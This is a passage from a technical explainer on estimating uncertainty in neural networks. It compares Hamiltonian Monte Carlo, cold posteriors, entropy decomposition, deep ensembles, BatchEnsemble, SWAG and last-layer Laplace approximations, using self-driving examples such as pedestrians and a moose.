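In small networks, independent bell curves and dropout also share a failure that no choice of prior or dropout rate can correct. Suppose a network predicts braking distance from speed, and its training data cover 20 to 30 and 80 to 90 kilometres per hour. It should be less certain at 55 than at 30 or 80. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that neither method can properly represent this difference in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If engineers shift the speeds so that 55 becomes zero, as is common, and the prediction's variance is 1 at both 30 and 80, then independent bell curves allow a variance of at most 2 at 55, and dropout allows at most 1.

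The reason is easiest to see for dropout. The variance of the output is a constant plus the sum of the hidden neurons' squared outputs, each multiplied by a positive constant. Plotted against speed, a ReLU neuron's output is zero on one side of some point and a straight line on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upward. A sum of such curves can sag in the middle but cannot form a hump there.

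Foong and colleagues checked that the posterior has the hump by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes much closer to the posterior, on a small problem with two groups of points. It gave markedly higher uncertainty between the groups, while the two approximations were as confident there as at the data. They also proved that two hidden layers are enough, in principle, to produce any continuous pattern of uncertainty, but in their experiments, training deeper networks often failed to find the right pattern.

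### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does not assume a shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lower where the posterior probability is higher. Only differences in height matter, so the height can omit $p(D)$, the intractable term in Bayes' theorem.

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Let it slide for many small steps, calculating the slope on the whole training set at each one.
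3. Compare its total energy, height plus motion, with the energy at the start. If the energy has not risen, keep the new position. If it has risen by $\Delta$, keep the new position with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, and otherwise record the old one again.
4. Repeat, discard the early positions, and average the predictions of the networks at the remaining ones.

The simulated particle's energy changes slightly because the time steps have a finite size, whereas a real particle without friction would keep its energy constant. Step 3 corrects for this error by accepting the new position with a probability that depends on the change in energy, which is 61% if the energy rises by 0.5. If run for long enough, the method produces samples from the true posterior.

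In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 512 of Google's AI chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set, whereas ordinary training might take a few hundred. They intended the run as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a procedure for engineers to use.

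Even this run did not explore the posterior completely, since three separate chains of samples differed on some of the weights. Their predictions matched much better, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains.

On ordinary test images, the sampled networks had higher accuracy, better logarithmic loss and similar calibration compared with an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image got lower confidence than a familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5.

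| Method | Other small photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis, a specialised detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The best available approximation to the posterior was therefore slightly better than an ensemble at this task but clearly worse than a method designed for it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse on test images corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions. It was the least robust method tested, and when the distortions were strong, even a single ordinary network outperformed it. Engineers often adopt Bayesian methods to cope with distribution shift, but if variational inference or dropout fails on foggy images, a more faithful approximation of the posterior will not necessarily do better.

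### Cold posteriors and the choice of prior

Wenzel and colleagues had already questioned the posterior itself in 2020. They found that Bayesian networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

$$p_T(\phi\mid D) \propto \big(p(D\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)\big)^{1/T}$$

This temperature $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits. If two weight settings have posterior probabilities of 80% and 20%, setting $T = 0.5$ squares both and rescales them to 94% and 6%. A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called cold. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary posterior, with $T = 1$, did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Lowering $T$ below 1 helped, which should not have happened if the model and the prior were right.

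Izmailov and colleagues trace the effect largely to data augmentation rather than to the prior, which Wenzel and colleagues suspected. Augmentation adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, which gives the network more evidence than the formula counts. Setting $T = 0.5$ counts every image twice, which may be a reasonable correction. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. In their own tests on film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and logarithmic loss of all the temperatures they tried.

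The test that removed the suspected cause from the original code is strong evidence for this explanation. Most engineers use augmentation, though, so a cold posterior may still suit them. Izmailov and colleagues also found that lower temperatures made the sampled networks considerably more robust to noisy images. Augmentation does not explain this result, because they trained those networks without it.

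The prior mattered less than Wenzel and colleagues had feared, at least for accuracy. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. A wide range of prior widths also worked, although very narrow priors hurt performance. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture matters more than the prior on its weights.

Other experiments show more sensitivity to the prior. When Blundell and colleagues replaced their prior, a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve, with a single bell curve, the error rate on digits rose from 1.32% to 2.04%. Foong and colleagues warn against the common practice of giving every weight a prior standard deviation of 1 regardless of the network's size. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, this gives the outputs a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training, when sensible values are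 around 1.

Test accuracy is a weak check on a prior. If the training set contains many labelled pedestrians, the data largely determine the predictions for pedestrians. The prior and the architecture matter more for an object with little or no training data, such as a moose, where they largely determine how much the sampled networks disagree. Ordinary test images cannot show whether that amount of disagreement is right.

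### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Once engineers have a set of sampled networks, they can separate disagreement between the networks from doubt within each one. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a list of probabilities:

$$H[p] = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

It is 0 bits when one label has 100% and 1 bit when two labels have 50% each. Let $p_\phi$ be the prediction of the network with weights $\phi$ and $\bar p$ the average over all sampled networks. Since $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_\phi$, the entropy of the average is

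$$H[\bar p] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\phi \sum_y p_\phi(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

Adding and subtracting the average entropy of the single networks gives

$$H[\bar p] = \mathbb{E}_\phi\, H[p_\phi] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\phi \sum_y p_\phi(y)\log_2\frac{p_\phi(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

The first term is the expected entropy of the networks' predictions. The second is the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from the mean prediction. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. It is zero only if all the networks predict the same probabilities.

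Here are two pairs of networks that choose between pedestrian and cyclist.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both pairs give the same average prediction, so the entropy of that average cannot distinguish them. The expected entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The first pair would then fit the blurred image at dusk, and the second an object for which the training data did not determine the answer. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used a split of this kind in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to find examples from which a network could still learn.

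### Objections to the two labels

The equation is exact, but the names for its terms are open to dispute. If someone considers every bias of a coin from 0% to 100% heads equally likely, the total entropy of the next toss is 1 bit. The expected entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, so the split labels most of the uncertainty aleatoric even though the person knows nothing about the coin. If the coin turns out to have two heads, further tosses drive the expected entropy toward zero, although more data are not supposed to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The expected entropy is an estimate of the noise, and it can be badly wrong when there is little data.

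Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, that mutual information can stay low when networks disagree but none is confident. For example, one network assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign, and another assigns 20%, 30% and 50%. Their most probable labels differ, but the mutual information is only 0.1 bits out of a total uncertainty of 1.6 bits.

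Schweighofer and colleagues, whom Gillis and Trappenberg also discuss, object that the split treats the average of the sampled networks as if it were the true prediction. They instead use the average KL divergence between pairs of networks. This measure is more sensitive to disagreement, but it becomes infinite when one network assigns 0% to a label and another assigns it a higher probability. A variant based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays between 0 and 1. Gillis and Trappenberg do not claim that any of these measures is best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and say that engineers have to test them on the task.

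The split also depends on the method used to obtain the networks. If variational inference makes the posterior too narrow, the sampled networks agree too much and the mutual information is too low. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that Monte Carlo dropout kept the mutual information of different inputs within a fairly narrow range. That may be good enough for ranking images by uncertainty, but not for setting a fixed alarm threshold.

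Even perfect samples would capture only uncertainty about the chosen model's weights. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from the error that arises when no setting of the weights is right. If the list of labels lacks "moose", all the networks may agree that a moose is a "cyclist", and the mutual information will be close to zero.

### Bayesian methods for large models

Sampling the posterior of a large language model as Izmailov and colleagues did is infeasible, and doubling its weights for variational inference would take a great deal of memory and computation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) therefore applies variational inference to a low-rank adapter. Such adapters are common in fine-tuning. They leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer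 with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. Giving each adapter weight a mean and a standard deviation adds little memory or computation.

Some recent work on language models uses "Bayesian" in a different sense. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) studies how a model updates its predictions as it reads more evidence in a prompt, and states that this does not involve a posterior over weights. A model could do this well and still give no sign that its training data were too sparse.

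An adapter's posterior covers only the weights that fine-tuning can change. The original weights are the same in every sample, so the spread of the answers doesn't reflect uncertainty about what the model learned before fine-tuning.

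## Ensembles of separately trained networks

Variational inference and dropout obtain all their sampled networks from one training run. A simpler way to get several networks that fit the training data is to train each one separately. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed doing this to estimate uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, engineers train about five networks of the same design on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different random order. The engineers average the predictions and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty.

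Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own random sample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A sample drawn with replacement, as large as the original data set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Random initial weights and random ordering of the training data already made the members differ enough.

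### A distance estimate from five networks

Suppose the networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian. Each outputs an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which describes how noisy it expects the measurement to be. If the true distance is $y$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an estimate that is off by 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.2 with a variance of 4 and 1.5 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so training pushes each network to predict a variance close to its typical squared error.

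The ensemble's estimate is the average $\bar\mu$ of its $M$ members' estimates, and its total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the noise that the members predict, which engineers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between the members' predictions, which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 metres, each with a variance of 1. The average prediction is 10 metres and the first term is 1. The squared deviations from the average add up to 2, so the second term is 2/5, or 0.4, and the total is 1.4. For an unfamiliar object, the members might predict 10, 14, 6, 10 and 10 metres, still each with a variance of 1. The second term would then be 6.4 and the total 7.4.

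An ensemble of five networks gives only a rough estimate of disagreement. If the networks' estimates follow a normal distribution, the first set of predictions gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1 for the true variance between networks.

For classification, engineers average the members' predicted probabilities and can measure disagreement by the mutual information. The logarithmic loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 90% and 50%, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged prediction of 70% has a loss of 0.357. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

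### Why random starts lead to different functions

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compared predictions as well as weights to find out whether training from different random starting weights leads to different functions.

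Fort and colleagues saved copies of a network at several stages of one training run and found that these copies mostly gave the same labels. Networks from different random starts had almost unrelated weights and disagreed much more often, although they were about equally accurate. Fort and colleagues also created variants of a single trained network with methods similar to dropout and variational inference. They then measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, using a measure that is zero if all predictions are identical.

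| Source of the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Independent bell curves around one trained network | 0.034 |

The loss forms a landscape over all possible weights, with many valleys where it is low. Each training run descends into a different valley, while the single-run methods explore only one. Earlier researchers had found that winding paths of low loss connect the valleys. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Networks with similarly low loss can therefore have learned different functions. D'Amour and colleagues described this underspecification, and the disagreement among an ensemble's networks gives a measure of it.

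The starting weights contributed more to the differences than the order of the images did. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same starting weights and image order did not give exactly the same predictions.

### Is an ensemble a Bayesian approximation?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and represents uncertainty about which one it is, so with enough data it concentrates on the best setting. An ensemble averages all its members regardless of the amount of data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider this an advantage when no single setting is right, because a combination of networks can represent functions that none of its members can.

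Others consider the ensemble Bayesian. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, call it a crude but practical approximation to the average over the posterior. Each training run finds one region of high posterior probability, and the ensemble weights these regions equally.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested one consequence of this view. They compared ordinary and shifted images on which individual ensemble members were, on average, equally uncertain. Exact Bayesian inference should still show more disagreement on the shifted images, and it did in a small example where they could compute it. But the ensemble members disagreed almost equally on both. They conclude that the members are not true samples from the posterior, though an ensemble may still be a biased approximation to it.

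Osband and colleagues' objection to dropout with a fixed rate also seems to apply to ensembles. If the members were trained for the same number of steps on a thousand copies of every example, they should disagree about as much as before. Izmailov and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that ensembles do well because they approximate the posterior. When they sampled the posterior far more faithfully, their predictions were less robust to corrupted images than an ensemble's. Disagreement among the members is best treated as a useful signal, but engineers have to check its scale on data.

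### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten members. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted test sets, in percentage points. Higher values are worse.

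| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles were also the most accurate method on corrupted images, and their advantage in calibration was largest under severe corruption. Temperature scaling achieved 7.8 of the ensemble's 9.0 points of calibration improvement in the median case on CIFAR-10, but less than a third of the improvement at the upper quartile on ImageNet. Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five members.

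Other methods did better than ensembles on some data sets. Variational inference performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, although Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems and give no ImageNet results for it. On a data set of advertising clicks, dropout had a median ECE of 8.5 points, compared with 10.0 for the ensemble and 9.7 for a single network.

### Recent comparisons

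In a July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, they also give top ratings to some methods that need only a single pass through one network. Their ratings summarise published work, not new experiments.

Recent experiments often test whether methods that need less computation can perform nearly as well as an ensemble. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for networks that separate real astronomical events from artefacts in telescope images. The training method already produces two networks, and an estimate based on these two was competitive in calibration with ensembles that need much more computation. Klein compared three methods on embedded processors: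 dropout, deep ensembles, and ensembles whose members share all but the last layer. The ensembles with shared layers gave the fastest predictions.

Neither result shows that the less computationally intensive method would match an ensemble under severe distribution shift on road images. The 2019 results are also limited because they come from networks that were typically overconfident, while some accurate newer networks are underconfident.

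### Averaging lowers confidence

Averaging the members' predictions generally makes them less confident. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but otherwise worsens it by making the ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery prove that, with two classes, even perfectly calibrated members produce a miscalibrated average if any two of them make different predictions.

For example, suppose half of all objects are pedestrians. One network uses only shape and another uses only movement. Each cue is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent among pedestrians and among other objects. Each network outputs 80% confidence, so it is calibrated. When both predict "pedestrian", their average confidence is also 80%, but by Bayes' theorem the true probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The ensemble is underconfident because averaging does not count the second cue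 as additional evidence.

Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem with mixup, a popular training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging their predictions increases the underconfidence. For dropout networks trained with mixup on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 4.9 points for single models to 9.1 for their average.

The remedy is to average the members' predictions first and then fit one temperature to the average. When training data were scarce, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. Calibrating each member separately before averaging works less well, because averaging then lowers confidence again. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that a single temperature works about equally well applied to all the members or to their average. Calibration is therefore a good reason to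 check an ensemble's temperature before using it, but a weak reason to avoid ensembles altogether. An underconfident network like ConvNeXt would probably need this correction.

The ranking of methods by logarithmic loss can also change with the temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) show this in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, and therefore compare methods only at each method's best temperature. Much of the apparent advantage of variational inference and dropout over a single ordinary network disappears in this comparison.

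Deep ensembles kept their advantage after this correction. Ashukha and colleagues asked how many separately trained networks were needed to match each method. Many methods that average dozens of samples were only as good as a handful of such networks, and no other method matched deep ensembles for the same number of passes at prediction time. The closest competitor was a single network that simply averaged its predictions over several random crops of an image, which came close to an ensemble with the same number of passes on ImageNet. Giving each ensemble member its own random crop improved the ensemble too. All these tests used ordinary images, so they do not show which method is best under distribution shift.

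### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues asked whether engineers need an ensemble at all. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had Brier scores (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set.

The two options also helped on largely the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on a single small network, image by image, and found that the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across a large collection of networks, performance on ordinary images predicted performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. Ensembles that mixed different architectures did no better. An ensemble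 therefore improves results under distribution shift about as much as its better results on ordinary images would predict.

This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the width of their networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. Both results can be right, because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images, and widening a network does not guarantee such a match. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be difficult to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. They advise against relying on disagreement between ensemble members to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but their shifted images all showed objects from the known classes, so the warning may not apply fully to an object from an unknown class,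 such as a moose.

### Less disagreement between larger networks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) raises the concern that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks as models grow. The effect is easiest to see when each member is itself an ensemble. If the probabilities from single networks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of independent groups of four have a standard deviation of 10, and the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of 5. With very large groups, the averages would all agree, even on an image on which the individual networks disagree. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way. As the groups grew, disagreement on photographs of house numbers fell sharply, and disagreement slowly became less useful for distinguishing these photographs from familiar images.

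In experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with each other while their accuracy stayed the same. An engineer could mistake the lower disagreement for a sign that the wider networks had learned more. Kirsch suspects that a wide network acts somewhat like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units, but admits that other explanations are possible.

Engineers can recover at least some of the lost disagreement in both cases. In an ensemble of ensembles, the disagreement still exists within each group, so they can recover it by keeping the individual predictions. For single large networks, Kirsch recovers some of it by splitting the network into varied smaller models. The loss may also matter less than it seems. On the digits, wider networks were slightly better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, even though their disagreement values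 were all lower. An alarm could still work after an upgrade to larger networks, but engineers would have to reset its threshold.

### When all the members are wrong

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error that they all share. If labellers marked pedestrians in high-visibility jackets as traffic signs, all the networks would learn the mistake from the same images, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look well supported.

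The ImageNet results show that the networks' errors overlap strongly. If five networks each had an error rate of 22.2% and their errors were independent, at least three of them would be wrong on only 7.6% of images, so a majority vote would have an error rate of at most 7.6%. The actual ensemble, which averaged the networks' probabilities, had an error rate of 19.1%. Part of the overlap occurs because some images are difficult or ambiguous for any network.

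Fort and colleagues measured how often their networks disagreed and compared this with the limit for networks whose errors are unrelated. For two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes, that limit is 18.9% of images. Separately trained networks disagreed less often than this, but more often than variants of a single network did.

Overlap also explains why adding members soon stops helping. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

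$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If the members' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the error variance to 60% of a single member's. Adding more members cannot bring it below 50%, because averaging does not reduce the error they share.

Objects from unknown classes can cause the same failure, because a moose that looks like a cyclist to one network may well look like one to all five. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, but they agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then added sequences from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best of the methods compared, yet fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at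 least 90% confidence were correct.

Training the members on different data could reduce the overlap, but splitting a fixed data set leaves each network with fewer examples. New data from another source could help, but engineers might do better to give it to every member.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five networks needs five times more memory than a single network, and five times more computation for training and for each prediction. A network with 25 million weights at four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, so five take up 500. The training runs are independent, so they can run at the same time if enough processors are available.

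Prediction time is harder to accommodate in a car. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, running five in sequence on one processor takes 100 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres in that time, compared with 0.4 metres for one network. Separate processors would avoid the added delay but increase the price and power consumption.

Dropout requires training and storing only one network. Ovadia and colleagues, however, used 128 passes per image for dropout and ten for the ensemble, so the ensemble needed far less computation per prediction in their experiments.

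## Cheaper uncertainty estimates from a single training run

If a car's computer is too slow to run five networks per image, it is also too slow for 128 dropout passes. Several methods try to match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates after training only one network, and most need only one pass per image. Each method saves computation by ignoring some of the ways separately trained networks can differ, and which differences it ignores largely determines which errors it misses.

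### Shared weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, store one set of weights $W$ for all the members of an ensemble. For each layer, member $i$ has two short lists of multipliers, $r_i$ for the outputs and $s_i$ for the inputs, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{T})$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. If a shared weight is 0.5 and its two multipliers are 1.2 and 0.9, the member's weight is 0.54. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each member adds only 2,000 multipliers. Training adjusts the weights and the multipliers together. A processor can then compute all the members' predictions in one batch and average them. For a 32-layer network with four members, BatchEnsemble added 10% more weights, while a full ensemble adds 300%. Wen and colleagues reported that it was competitive with full ensembles in accuracy and uncertainty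 and made predictions three times as fast.

Later tests on images were less favourable. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the members disagreed on photographs of house numbers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.277 for a deep ensemble, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were close to those of a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same labels.

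Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the shared weights, whose common gradient outweighs the small differences that the multipliers introduce. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks. This limit alone does not make the members agree, because that fraction could still contain very different networks.

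The finding may not hold for all networks or all data. Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for at least 250 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the newer study. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tables of numbers and on time series. In one test, they trained on California house prices without the extreme cases, then tested on those cases. The average variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The smaller rise was arguably better, because both methods had a typical error of about 0.18, or 0.03 when squared, which is closer to BatchEnsemble's total predicted variance of 0.11 than to the deep ensemble's 0.42.

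### Weights from the end of training

Gradient descent passes through many settings of the weights before it stops. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduces SWAG, a method that starts from a trained network and uses the last several settings to approximate the posterior over the weights.

1. Continue training with a constant, fairly large step size, so that the weights keep moving around the region of low loss.
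2. Record the weights at regular intervals, and calculate the mean and variance of each one.
3. Store how far each of the last $K$ recorded settings lies from the running mean.
4. Draw new networks from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to these records, and average their predictions.

If the recorded values of one weight are 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, its mean is 0.50 and its standard deviation is about 0.03. Each new network has the weights

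$$\bar\phi + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the mean, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains the variances, $D$ contains the stored deviations, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random draws from a standard bell curve. Because of the last term, weights that moved together during training also vary together in the samples. The independent bell curves of variational inference cannot represent this.

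Maddox and colleagues found that the fitted distribution matched the posterior well along the main directions in which the weights had moved. They expect it to be too narrow in most other directions, because training explores only a small part of the space of possible weights. Like variational inference, SWAG describes only one region of good weights.

For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, SWAG had a logarithmic loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. The comparison somewhat favours SWAG because the ensembles' temperature had not been adjusted. SWAG was less useful for detecting unfamiliar images, which is usually scored by AUROC, or how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.913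 for SWAG, 0.921 for a single network and 0.940 for an ensemble.

SWAG saves training time but not prediction time. Daxberger and colleagues found that it took almost twice as long to train as a single network and, with the recommended 30 samples, more than ten times as long to make predictions. With $K = 20$, it also requires storing 22 extra copies of the weights, which take up 2.2 gigabytes for a 100-megabyte network.

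### A bell curve over the last layer

The Laplace approximation can be added to a finished network without any further training. Like SWAG, it centres a bell-shaped distribution on one setting of the weights, but it takes the width from the curvature of the loss. Near the trained weights $\hat\phi$, the total training loss, including the penalty on large weights, is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\phi) + \tfrac12(\phi-\hat\phi)^{T} H (\phi-\hat\phi)$$

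where $H$ is the Hessian, the grid of curvatures that influence functions also use. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, so it is approximately a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The less the training data constrain a weight, the wider its distribution. Because the total loss adds up over examples, a thousand times as much data makes the distribution about 32 times narrower. Dropout with a fixed rate does not respond to the amount of data in this way.

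The Hessian of a whole network is too large to compute, so Daxberger and colleagues recommend applying the method only to the last layer and approximating that layer's Hessian with two smaller matrices. They found that this also usually worked better than treating every weight as uncertain.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that the last layer is enough to stop confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. Let $h$ be the list of features that the last layer receives, $w$ its trained weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. With two classes, the gap between the logits is $w\cdot h$, and averaging over the uncertain weights approximately replaces it with

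$$z = \frac{w\cdot h}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,h^{T}\Sigma h}}$$

Far from the data, a ReLU network's features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator then grows at the same rate as the square root, so $z$ approaches a constant. With one feature, a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, confidence changes as follows:

| Feature | Ordinary confidence | Confidence with the Laplace approximation |
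|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

Confidence levels off above 50%. A variance of 16 would limit it to 69% far away but would also lower it to 68% at a feature value of 1. Engineers control this trade-off through the prior. The formula never changes the sign of the gap, so with two classes the predicted labels stay the same. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the limit only for two classes and relied on experiments for more than two.

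Treating the features as certain is the method's main weakness. If the earlier layers produce the same features for a moose as for a cyclist, the last layer cannot distinguish them. Daxberger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The default version lowered average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76% to 69%, but it was barely better at recognising which images were unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.922 compared with 0.921 for the single network.

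### Distance from the training data

A second group of methods changes the features themselves, so that unusual inputs remain unusual inside the network. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A network that only has to separate pedestrians from cyclists can discard everything else about an image, including the antlers of a moose. Researchers call the result feature collapse. To prevent it, the features $h(x)$ should satisfy

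$$c_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \le c_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

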